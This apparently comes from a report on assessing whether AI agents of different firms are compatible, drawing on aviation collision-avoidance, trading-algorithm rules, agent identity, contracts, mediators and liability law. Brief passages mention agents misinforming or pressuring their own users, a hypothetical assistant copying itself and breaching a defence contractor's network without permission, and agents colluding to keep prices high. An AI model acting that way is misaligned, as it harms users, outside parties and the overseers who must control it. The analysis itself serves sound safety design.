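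The Überlingen disaster exposed a weakness outside the TCAS units. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the final minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A controller in Zurich, who was handling all of his centre's traffic alone, noticed the conflict too late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the TCAS units directed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

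These instructions were complementary, as the standard requires, and the investigators found no sign that either unit had malfunctioned. The Boeing's crew followed their unit. The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending on the controller's instruction and continued to do so, although the copilot questioned this twice. Both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet.

The BFU found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, whereas TCAS only works if pilots put it first. The controller didn't know that the TCAS units had issued instructions. The Boeing's crew reported their instruction by radio 23 seconds after receiving it, but other transmissions overlapped with the message and he missed it. The investigators recommended that pilots follow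 TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous, and that TCAS units send their instructions to controllers automatically.

An assessor who had tested only the two units together would have passed them. The same could happen with the factory's and supplier's agents. The factory's manager might be able to cancel a deal after the agents have agreed on it, while the supplier ships as soon as they agree. The firms could then end up in a dispute even if the agents' messages match perfectly. A joint test should establish who can override each agent and how quickly the other side learns of an override.

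Later experience also revealed a flaw in the units' logic. If two aircraft were close in altitude and moving vertically in the same direction, and only one crew obeyed its unit, version 7.0 might not reverse its instructions when it should. Version 7.1 added logic for this situation. It also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old instruction by increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. One airline's records might not have shown either problem, so somebody had to collect incidents from many operators and change the standard for all of them.

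The analogy with commercial agents fails mainly because their objectives conflict. Both crews want to avoid a collision and neither minds much which aircraft climbs, so using transponder addresses to break ties harms neither crew. In the delivery example, a similar rule could make the agent with the higher address accept the other side's preferred fee. The part would ship, but the rule would move $3,000 from one firm to the other, and firms would compete for low addresses.

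TCAS units choose from a short list of vertical manoeuvres, so it is practical to simulate a wide range of encounters, but a language-model agent can propose a new warranty, a partial shipment or a threat to go elsewhere. A few words of instruction can also change its behaviour without changing its version number. ICAO's members oversee the airlines that use TCAS, but no authority oversees every agent on the open web.

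### Testing trading algorithms

Financial markets are closer to commerce because the firms in them compete. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to have clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. These methods must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress.

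The firm must also test whether its systems work properly with those of the exchange or other trading venue. This conformance test, as the European Commission defines it, covers whether the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic, which pairs buyers' orders with sellers', and whether it correctly processes the venue's data. Firms must run their tests separately from live trading. At least once a year, they must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The European Commission also requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately if something goes wrong in live trading.

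The chapter on the *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues* in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to have each member certify that it has tested its algorithms to avoid causing or worsening disorderly trading, and explain how it tested them. Venues must also offer members a place to test, such as a simulation that reproduces live trading as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions. During live trading, venues must limit the number of orders each member can send per second, check orders before they reach the market, and have ways to manage sharp price movements.

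These rules divide the work sensibly. Each firm examines and certifies its own algorithm, the venue provides a better test setting than any firm could build alone, and both can intervene if the tests miss something. But the rules don't require competing firms to test their algorithms together, and the conformance test only checks how an algorithm works with the venue. Two algorithms could both pass and still withdraw from the market at the same moment, as many firms' systems did in the flash crash of 2010.

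The standard of "disorderly trading" also covers less than compatibility does. An algorithm that steadily loses its owner's money can meet the venue's standard if it doesn't disturb the market. Two algorithms that keep a price high can also meet it, unless the venue or a competition authority notices the pattern.

Such rules would be harder to apply to general-purpose agents. An exchange receives every order in a fixed format and can reject or cancel it. The factory's agent might negotiate by email, through a web form and through the supplier's own system, so no single venue would carry the whole negotiation. The rule about substantial updates would also need rewriting. A trading firm usually knows when it changes its algorithm, but a developer might update the language model behind the factory's agent without the factory changing anything.

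### What agents disclose to each other

An assessor's verdict helps the supplier only if the supplier can tell that the agent it is dealing with is the one the assessor tested. Agents therefore need a reliable way to identify themselves.

Current protocols provide some of the information an assessment needs. Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, in 2025 and later passed it to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its name, its provider, its skills and how other agents can log in. The standard card has no field for the agent's objective, its risk attitude, its principal's limits or the results of any joint test. Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data and doesn't provide that information either.

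Payment companies have made agents easier to recognise. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and the banks involved see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Agents can also use a scheme called Web Bot Auth to attach identity markers to ordinary web requests, even if the website doesn't ask for them.

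None of these schemes covers every agent. Technical standards for agents' credentials already exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by offering free, automatic certificates that browsers accept. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know who will rely on it. Current systems handle this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits an agent that books one delivery better than one that runs for a year.

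Weak identity also makes an agent's reputation hard to judge. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. A supplier that collected 88 good references for the factory's agent could therefore be hearing from a single owner. Reputation systems could count one owner's references as one, but only if somebody had verified who owned each agent.

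A perfect identity scheme could show that an assessor tested this agent, with this model and these instructions, against a particular partner, but not that the two agents are compatible. If the credential names only the agent and its owner, the factory could switch to a more aggressive version and keep using the old result.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering security, identity and how agents from different organisations work together. It addresses agents with different owners more directly than the other public efforts described here. Common message formats and reliable identities let the factory's and supplier's agents understand and recognise each other, but the agents can still name different delivery fees.

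### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the organisations that provide or use an AI system, and separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must describe in their technical documentation how the system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. But each provider may know little about the other systems, and the Act doesn't require the systems' owners to test them together. The Act also doesn't list ordinary purchasing as a high-risk use.

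California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to companies that develop the most powerful models. The largest of them must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to do so, but they don't have to hire an independent auditor. The law focuses on disasters, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If two suppliers' agents overcharged for bearings, the harm would be far below that threshold, and the developer of the underlying model might never learn about it.

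Neither law would require anyone to test the factory's agent with the supplier's, so the two firms would have to arrange the test by contract. They could have a third party draw an auditor at random from an approved list and pay the auditor a fixed fee from money the firms deposit in advance. The contract could fix the test scenarios and each firm's minimum gain, and require a new test whenever either firm changes its agent's model or instructions. It could also state who may cancel a deal and by when. Someone other than the two firms, such as a trade association or a customers' group, would need to set the minimum for outsiders.

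A factory whose agent meets an unknown supplier on the open web has no such contract. Its agent can check the supplier's identity, ask for proof of authority and keep the first order small enough that the factory could afford to lose the money.

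## What should follow when agents prove incompatible?

Suppose that in a joint test, the factory's and supplier's agents name different delivery fees in four trials out of ten, and each time the part fails to ship. Before the firms give up on this pair of agents, they should find out why it fails, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. An assessor can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the test.

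| Cause | Sign in the test | First response |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken instruction** | Failures stop when the principal rewords the instruction | Correct it and retest |
| **Clashing incentives** | Each agent gains by a choice that leaves both worse off | Change the payoffs |
| **Different risk attitudes** | The agents have the same estimates but choose differently | Guarantee or share the loss |
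| **Breached risk limit** | A deal exceeds the loss one principal will accept | Find a safer option or ask that principal |
| **Aims that cannot both be met** | No available outcome gives both principals their minimum | Add options, change partners or apply a default rule |

A mistaken instruction is the easiest cause of incompatibility to check. If the factory's manager wrote "pay $3,000" but meant "pay about $3,000 if you can", correcting that sentence may solve the problem, and a payment between the firms would be wasted. A payment also can't fix a breached risk limit, because the principal has ruled out that loss at any price. If no available outcome meets both sides' minimums, better agents will reach the impasse sooner but won't resolve it.

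### Contracts that change the payoffs

Contracts are most useful when incentives clash. In this prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

An agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does, so both defect and get 1. If they first sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 2.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 2.5, more than the 1 from joint defection, where the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does, so if the contract works, both cooperate and neither has to pay.

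Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) study contracts of this kind in *Get It in Writing*. One agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between the agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, each agent still chooses its own actions. They prove that if the agents can observe everything relevant and the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats achieves the highest possible total payoff.

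They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents by trial and error in five games. In one, agents eat apples that grow only while a river is clean, but cleaning the river earns no reward. A contract lets the apple eaters give an agent some of their reward for each piece of waste it removes. In another, slow cars approach a merge ahead of an ambulance. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by only 1, so the ambulance can give the cars some of its reward for letting it through and still benefit. Agents with contracts generally earned much more in total than agents trained separately. The exception was an apple-harvesting game with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

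A contract can maximise total welfare and still leave one side no better off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the proposer could demand a further payment of 2 for signing. It would then get 5 and its partner 1, the same as the partner would get without a contract. If each principal's agreed minimum is 2, the agents are still incompatible under this contract. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce total welfare. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because their theorem can then fail.

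The simulations also assumed perfect enforcement. The software moved the rewards itself, so no agent could break a contract. Two firms would need someone to hold deposits and determine who defected. If that person catches only half of all defections, a 2.5 payment has an expected value of only 1.25, and defection becomes profitable again unless the payment is raised above 4. The agents must also take the payment into account, and an agent whose instructions mention only on-time delivery won't respond to a fine on the factory.

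### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* tested contracts and other arrangements with six language-model agents. The models were no newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent was told to maximise its own points, and they played one another in four social dilemmas, with three trials per combination. For contracts, every agent drafted a proposal, the agents voted, and the winning contract took effect only if all accepted it. In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn more.

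| Arrangement | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **New partners with visible histories** | 0.23–0.32 | Not calculated |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, nearly all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them. Even under contracts, everyone rejecting the terms and defecting remains an equilibrium. The gains were also uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than its payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error. An assessor who checked only whether contracts raised the average would miss this difference.

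Both sides need to agree to the contract. *CoopEval* cites Jackson and Wilkie (2005), who showed that payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to them separately. Payments are also less useful when the parties place different values on what is transferred, as with an heirloom that means little to its new owner.

*CoopEval* warns that agents may use the same tools to collude. In the earlier bearing market, a supplier that undercut the $60 price could earn about $800 more that week. A contract that fined it $900 for undercutting would make undercutting unprofitable and keep the price at $60, at the buyers' expense. The firms therefore have to check any contract against the minimum for outsiders as well as their own.

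### Guarantees for cautious agents

Agents that differ only in caution need reassurance more than penalties. In the earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, the agent with square-root utility hunted stag only if it put p, the chance that its partner would do so, at 0.71 or more. Suppose someone guarantees 1 to any agent that hunts stag alone. The cautious agent's expected utility from hunting stag becomes

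2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p,

which exceeds the 1.41 from hunting hare once p is above 0.41. The threshold falls further if the money comes from the partner that hunted hare, because leaving the stag hunt then costs that partner 1.

| Who pays the guarantee | Risk-neutral agent's threshold | Square-root agent's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **No guarantee** | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **An outsider** | 0.33 | 0.41 |
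| **The partner that hunted hare** | 0.25 | 0.29 |

If both agents set p at 0.6, either kind of guarantee leads both to hunt stag, and nobody has to pay out. But the partner's promise is worthless if the partner can't pay, so the cautious agent may want a deposit or an insurer.

An agent could also buy its own insurance. At p = 0.6, an insurer that pays out 1 if the hunt fails would have to charge at least 0.4 to break even. At that premium, the cautious agent's expected utility from hunting stag is about 1.45, slightly more than the 1.41 from hunting hare. If the insurer charged 0.5 to cover its expenses, the expected utility from hunting stag would fall just below that from hunting hare, and the agent would decline the insurance.

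The parties must also be able to prove which one abandoned the other. For the shared truck, the carrier's booking records would show this. If the joint project were a new product, each firm could claim that the other had stopped trying, and the guarantee might cause a new dispute.

### Changing the agents or using a mediator

A firm can instead change its agent's mandate, which is a good solution if the agent is more cautious than its principal. If the principal is just as cautious, a bolder agent may coordinate better by taking risks that the principal wanted to avoid. The principal should therefore know what it could lose before approving the change.

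Changing a whole market is harder. Making too few agents bolder can leave a population worse off. Adding bold newcomers takes more agents than changing existing ones, because the newcomers also enlarge the population they have to influence. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a planner can either change 34 of 100 risk-neutral agents or add 51 new ones. The changed agents must also be bold enough. If they still need more than a 50% chance of cooperation before they hunt stag, changing more of them doesn't help.

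A mediator leaves the agents as they are but offers to choose for them. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, it promises to cooperate for both agents if both delegate their choice, and to defect for the one that delegates if only one does. If the other agent delegates, delegating yields 3, while acting alone yields at most 1. If the other agent acts alone, delegating yields the same as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

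The mediator doesn't need to move money or impose fines, but both sides have to trust it to follow the announced plan. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning plan would have helped them, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts in the mixed population. Mediators also can't add outcomes to the game, so if every outcome leaves one principal below its minimum, the mediator can only choose which principal that is.

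Some failures come more from badly handled messages than from incentives. Albayaydh and Zhao built software that checks whether an agent's message follows the rules of a negotiation before the other agent receives it. In their bargaining test, two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of unstructured conversations, and both reached 100% with a structured procedure. Checking messages also made the results less variable. However, the high agreement rates in unstructured conversations left little room for improvement, and an offer can follow every rule and still be one the other principal should refuse. A three-party allocation task succeeded only 4.2% of the time, so the approach still needs work beyond simple bargaining.

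### Safe Pareto improvements

The firms in the delivery problem may reject even an easy solution. They could agree to set the fee at $4,500 if the two fees differ, which would give each of them a gain of $3,500. But a factory that expects the supplier's agent to give way expects to gain $5,000 without this rule, so it may refuse. The supplier may be just as confident that the factory's agent will give way, and each firm has a reason to claim such confidence even if it doesn't feel it.

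In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for agreements that avoid this dispute. In their model, principals delegate a game to representatives and can jointly change the options and goals they give them. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no principal worse off and at least one better off, however the representatives would have played the original game. The principals therefore don't have to agree on who would have won.

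*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two agents in a dispute can each insist or yield.

| Agents' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both insist** | −9 / −9 | −2 / −2 |
| **First insists, second yields** | 5 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| **First yields, second insists** | 1 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
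| **Both yield** | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. As with any change of scale, the agents' preferences stay the same, so they should make the same choices as before. Whatever they choose, neither side does worse, and at least one does better.

The extra value comes from having the second agent concede completely, which gives the first agent 8 and the second nothing. This is the highest total available, but the second agent would never concede completely unaided, because yielding always gives it a higher payoff. To get that total, the agents play the dispute symbolically, by writing "insist" or "yield" on slips of paper. Unless both write "insist", the second agent concedes and the first pays it enough to produce the payoffs in the table. If both write "insist", a random draw gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash, and otherwise both yield. The risk of a real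 clash has to remain, because agents that could insist without danger would insist more often.

This reasoning assumes that the principals can make binding joint commitments and that payments transfer value without loss. It also assumes that the agents never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other agent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and scale. Language-model agents may not meet the last condition. In the multilingual prisoner's dilemma experiment described earlier, GPT-4o became more selfish when the researchers shrank every penalty by the same factor. An assessor should therefore run the agents in both versions of the game before relying on the guarantee.

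Finding such agreements can also be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that under certain assumptions about how representatives play, the search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for their versions of the problem. In tests on random two-player games, allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one, since the sides could bargain over how to divide the gains.

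They also propose selling the risk of a clash to an outsider. In the same dispute without the option to concede, the two sides promise to yield regardless of what their agents write on the slips. If both agents wrote "insist", each side pays the outsider 12 and ends up with −9, the same as in a real clash. If the outsider expects each agent to insist one time in six, the promise is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, which the outsider pays in advance and the two sides share. This avoids a real clash, but the outsider profits when both agents insist, so the scheme requires that the outsider can't influence the agents.

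Other versions need different commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use a certain option. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate only when their original choices would waste potential gains. For example, two delivery programs that name different fees could then settle on $4,500. Renegotiation leaves neither firm worse off than the same programs would have without it. But if the prospect of renegotiation leads the firms to write tougher programs, they could end up worse off than with the programs they would otherwise have chosen.

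Commitments can also make conflict worse. If two agents each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing the other's demand, neither can back down. A firm should therefore avoid irrevocable commitments until it can see what the other side has committed to.

### Encounters that nobody can decline

A purchasing agent can turn down a supplier, but a self-driving car can't leave the road just because the car ahead seems untrustworthy, and it has no time to negotiate a contract. Human drivers make way for an ambulance by following a default rule they learned in advance, such as pulling over to a particular side. The two models trained on American and Indian conventions failed because they had learned different defaults.

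Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of default rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under these rules, a car must keep a safe distance from the car in front, avoid reckless cut-ins, give way when others take its right of way, and slow down where it can't see well. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so. The minimum distance behind another car is

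vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the following car's speed and w is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate by up to a during that time, and then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b = 4, both in metres per second squared. If the following car assumes the car in front can brake at no more than B = 6, it keeps a distance of about 32 metres. If the car in front can brake at 9, the formula requires about 43 metres. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the same rule and still build cars that collide, because they made different assumptions about braking.

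IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an international engineering association, describes the assumptions a safety model should include about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how hard they may brake. It doesn't set values for them, so manufacturers or regulators still have to close the 11-metre gap.

Such rules face other objections. A car that assumes the worst may leave such a large gap that other drivers keep entering it, which forces the car to slow down again. Drivers may also learn that an automated car will always give way, and exploit this. The formula assumes that the car measures speeds and distances correctly, and it can't protect a car from someone who drives outside the assumed limits. The proposal mainly aims to prevent a car from causing a crash, but a passenger can still die in a crash that somebody else caused. An assessor judging compatibility would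 have to count that death too.

Some commercial encounters are also hard to avoid, such as when two haulage firms must use the same loading dock. "First come, first served" may be a good default, but defaults can favour one side. They also affect negotiations, because neither side will accept less than it would get without a deal. For the delivery, the firms could alternate between fees of $3,000 and $6,000, which would give each an average gain of $3,500. But alternating still fails if each firm needs at least $3,000 from every delivery, because one of them gains only $2,000 on each.

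### Refusal, narrower permissions and referral

Refusing to deal with an incompatible partner is the safest response when a firm can avoid that partner, but the firms lose $7,000 in potential gains on each delivery they abandon. If another supplier could deliver the same part at a cost of $3,000 instead of $1,000, there would still be $5,000 to gain, so switching would reduce the total gain by only $2,000. A firm with no alternative has more reason to try to make the two agents compatible.

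A firm can preserve some of the trade by narrowing its agent's permissions. The factory might let its agent buy only from approved suppliers, or forbid it to change delivery dates. A spending cap should apply to the total over a period, since an agent with a $500 limit per order could split a $5,000 purchase into ten orders. If an agent has breached a risk limit, the firm should preferably block the forbidden option in software, because an agent that has ignored an instruction once may ignore it again.

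The firms can also refer decisions to people. Reid and colleagues explain that the software around a language model can include approval checkpoints, where a person must consent before the agent acts. Suppose the factory's manager takes two hours to answer, which costs the factory $1,000, but always secures the $4,500 fee. If the manager handles every order, the factory gains $2,500 per delivery. If the agents act alone and fail to agree on four orders in ten, the factory gains an average of $2,100, assuming that they agree on the low and high fees equally often. The average rises to $3,100 if the agents refer only the orders on which they disagree.

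Selective referral works only if the agents notice the problem before it does harm. Two agents that agree on a disastrous warranty won't refer it to anyone. Referrals can also overload people. If 60 orders a day each need ten minutes of attention, one manager has ten hours of work and may start approving them without reading. The agent also influences what the manager sees, and may misinform or pressure its own user, as some agents did in the study by Pan and colleagues.

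Firms can also abuse refusal. Suppose one of the two bearing suppliers runs the marketplace and excludes its rival's agent as unsafe. It can then raise the price from $30 to $60 and earn $1,600 a week instead of $350. The buyers lose as much as they would if the two suppliers colluded. The rival's agent may still be unsafe, so the marketplace should have to show that its own agent passed the same test and that a narrower restriction, such as a spending cap, wouldn't have been enough.

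### Appeals and reassessment

A firm whose agent fails should be able to see the record and challenge the decision. It might show that the assessor tested an old version, gave the agents less time than they would get in practice, or blamed its agent for the partner's mistake. It might also challenge the agreed minimum, or offer a contract that would fix the problem. The assessor may have to withhold some scenarios so that firms can't train their agents to pass them. An independent reviewer could then examine those scenarios.

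Chance is another ground for appeal. Suppose an assessor rejects any pair that fails at least once in 300 runs. A good pair with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 26% chance of rejection, while a bad pair with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance of approval. If the assessor retested every rejected pair once, the bad pair's chance of approval would nearly double.

Adding the new runs to the old ones is better. The assessor could allow an appeal only after a single failure, and approve the pair if it then completed another 300 runs without one. One failure in 600 runs puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.8%. This procedure would approve about 64% of the good pairs that the first test rejected, but would raise a bad pair's chance of approval by less than one percentage point. The calculation assumes independent runs, so the assessor should also investigate the failure.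 A warranty that bankrupts the supplier once in 600 deals may be unacceptable even if the failure rate is low enough to pass the test.

The agents need a new test whenever either one is updated or the stakes increase. A short test can catch large changes. Fifty runs have a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one failure if an update raises the failure rate to 10%, but only about a 39% chance if it raises the rate to 1%. During a full test, the firms could return to smaller orders instead of stopping all trade.

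Repairs also need to be reassessed when payoffs change. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 6, a fine of 2.5 no longer deters defection, and the firms need one above 3. A rejected pair should be retested after a relevant improvement. Otherwise an early failure could keep a supplier out of a market long after it has fixed its agent.

### Liability for a known incompatibility

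Suppose an assessor warns two firms that their agents often misread each other's delivery dates. The firms use the agents anyway, and a hospital that depends on one firm's factory runs out of equipment. A court may have to establish which agent did what, and for whom, before it can decide who should pay.

It can be difficult to trace an action to the agent responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who asks an assistant to improve a home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. Months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can identify the one that authorised the connection. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must be able to connect every AI action to a human principal.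 They also want the law to distinguish between AI agents, so that penalties can influence those whose choices no person reviews.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate traceable to the owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues also expect such corporations to avoid incurring damages, because losing money would make it harder for the agents to pursue their goals. That incentive is weak if a corporation has only $10,000 and can cause a $1 million loss. Lawmakers could require insurance or a deposit to cover the difference.

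Even perfect identification of the agents doesn't settle who is at fault when they are incompatible. A certificate might prove that the factory's agent named $3,000 and the supplier's named $6,000, but neither figure was wrong by itself. The harm came from using the agents together, so the assessor's warning is important evidence of what each firm knew about the combination.

A well-known test in US negligence law, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the agents have a 5% chance of causing an $8,000 loss, the expected harm is $400. Under Hand's test, a firm that knew this and declined a $100 repair would be negligent. Courts don't always reason this way, and the calculation is less useful when nobody can estimate the probability.

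The two firms can divide their own losses by contract. They might agree that whichever firm keeps using its agent after a warning pays for the resulting failures, unless the other firm also knew of the warning and agreed to continue. If the supplier hid an update that caused the problem, it should bear the cost, and an assessor that falsified a test should share it. Such a contract doesn't bind the hospital, which could still sue any firm that owed it a duty of care.

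Making firms liable only for problems they know about would give them a reason not to test. A firm that never commissioned an assessment could claim ignorance, while a more careful competitor would have a damaging report in its files. Courts or lawmakers could reduce this incentive by treating failure to carry out a reasonable test as a fault in itself. They could also give firms credit for testing, reporting a problem promptly and suspending the agents until it is fixed.
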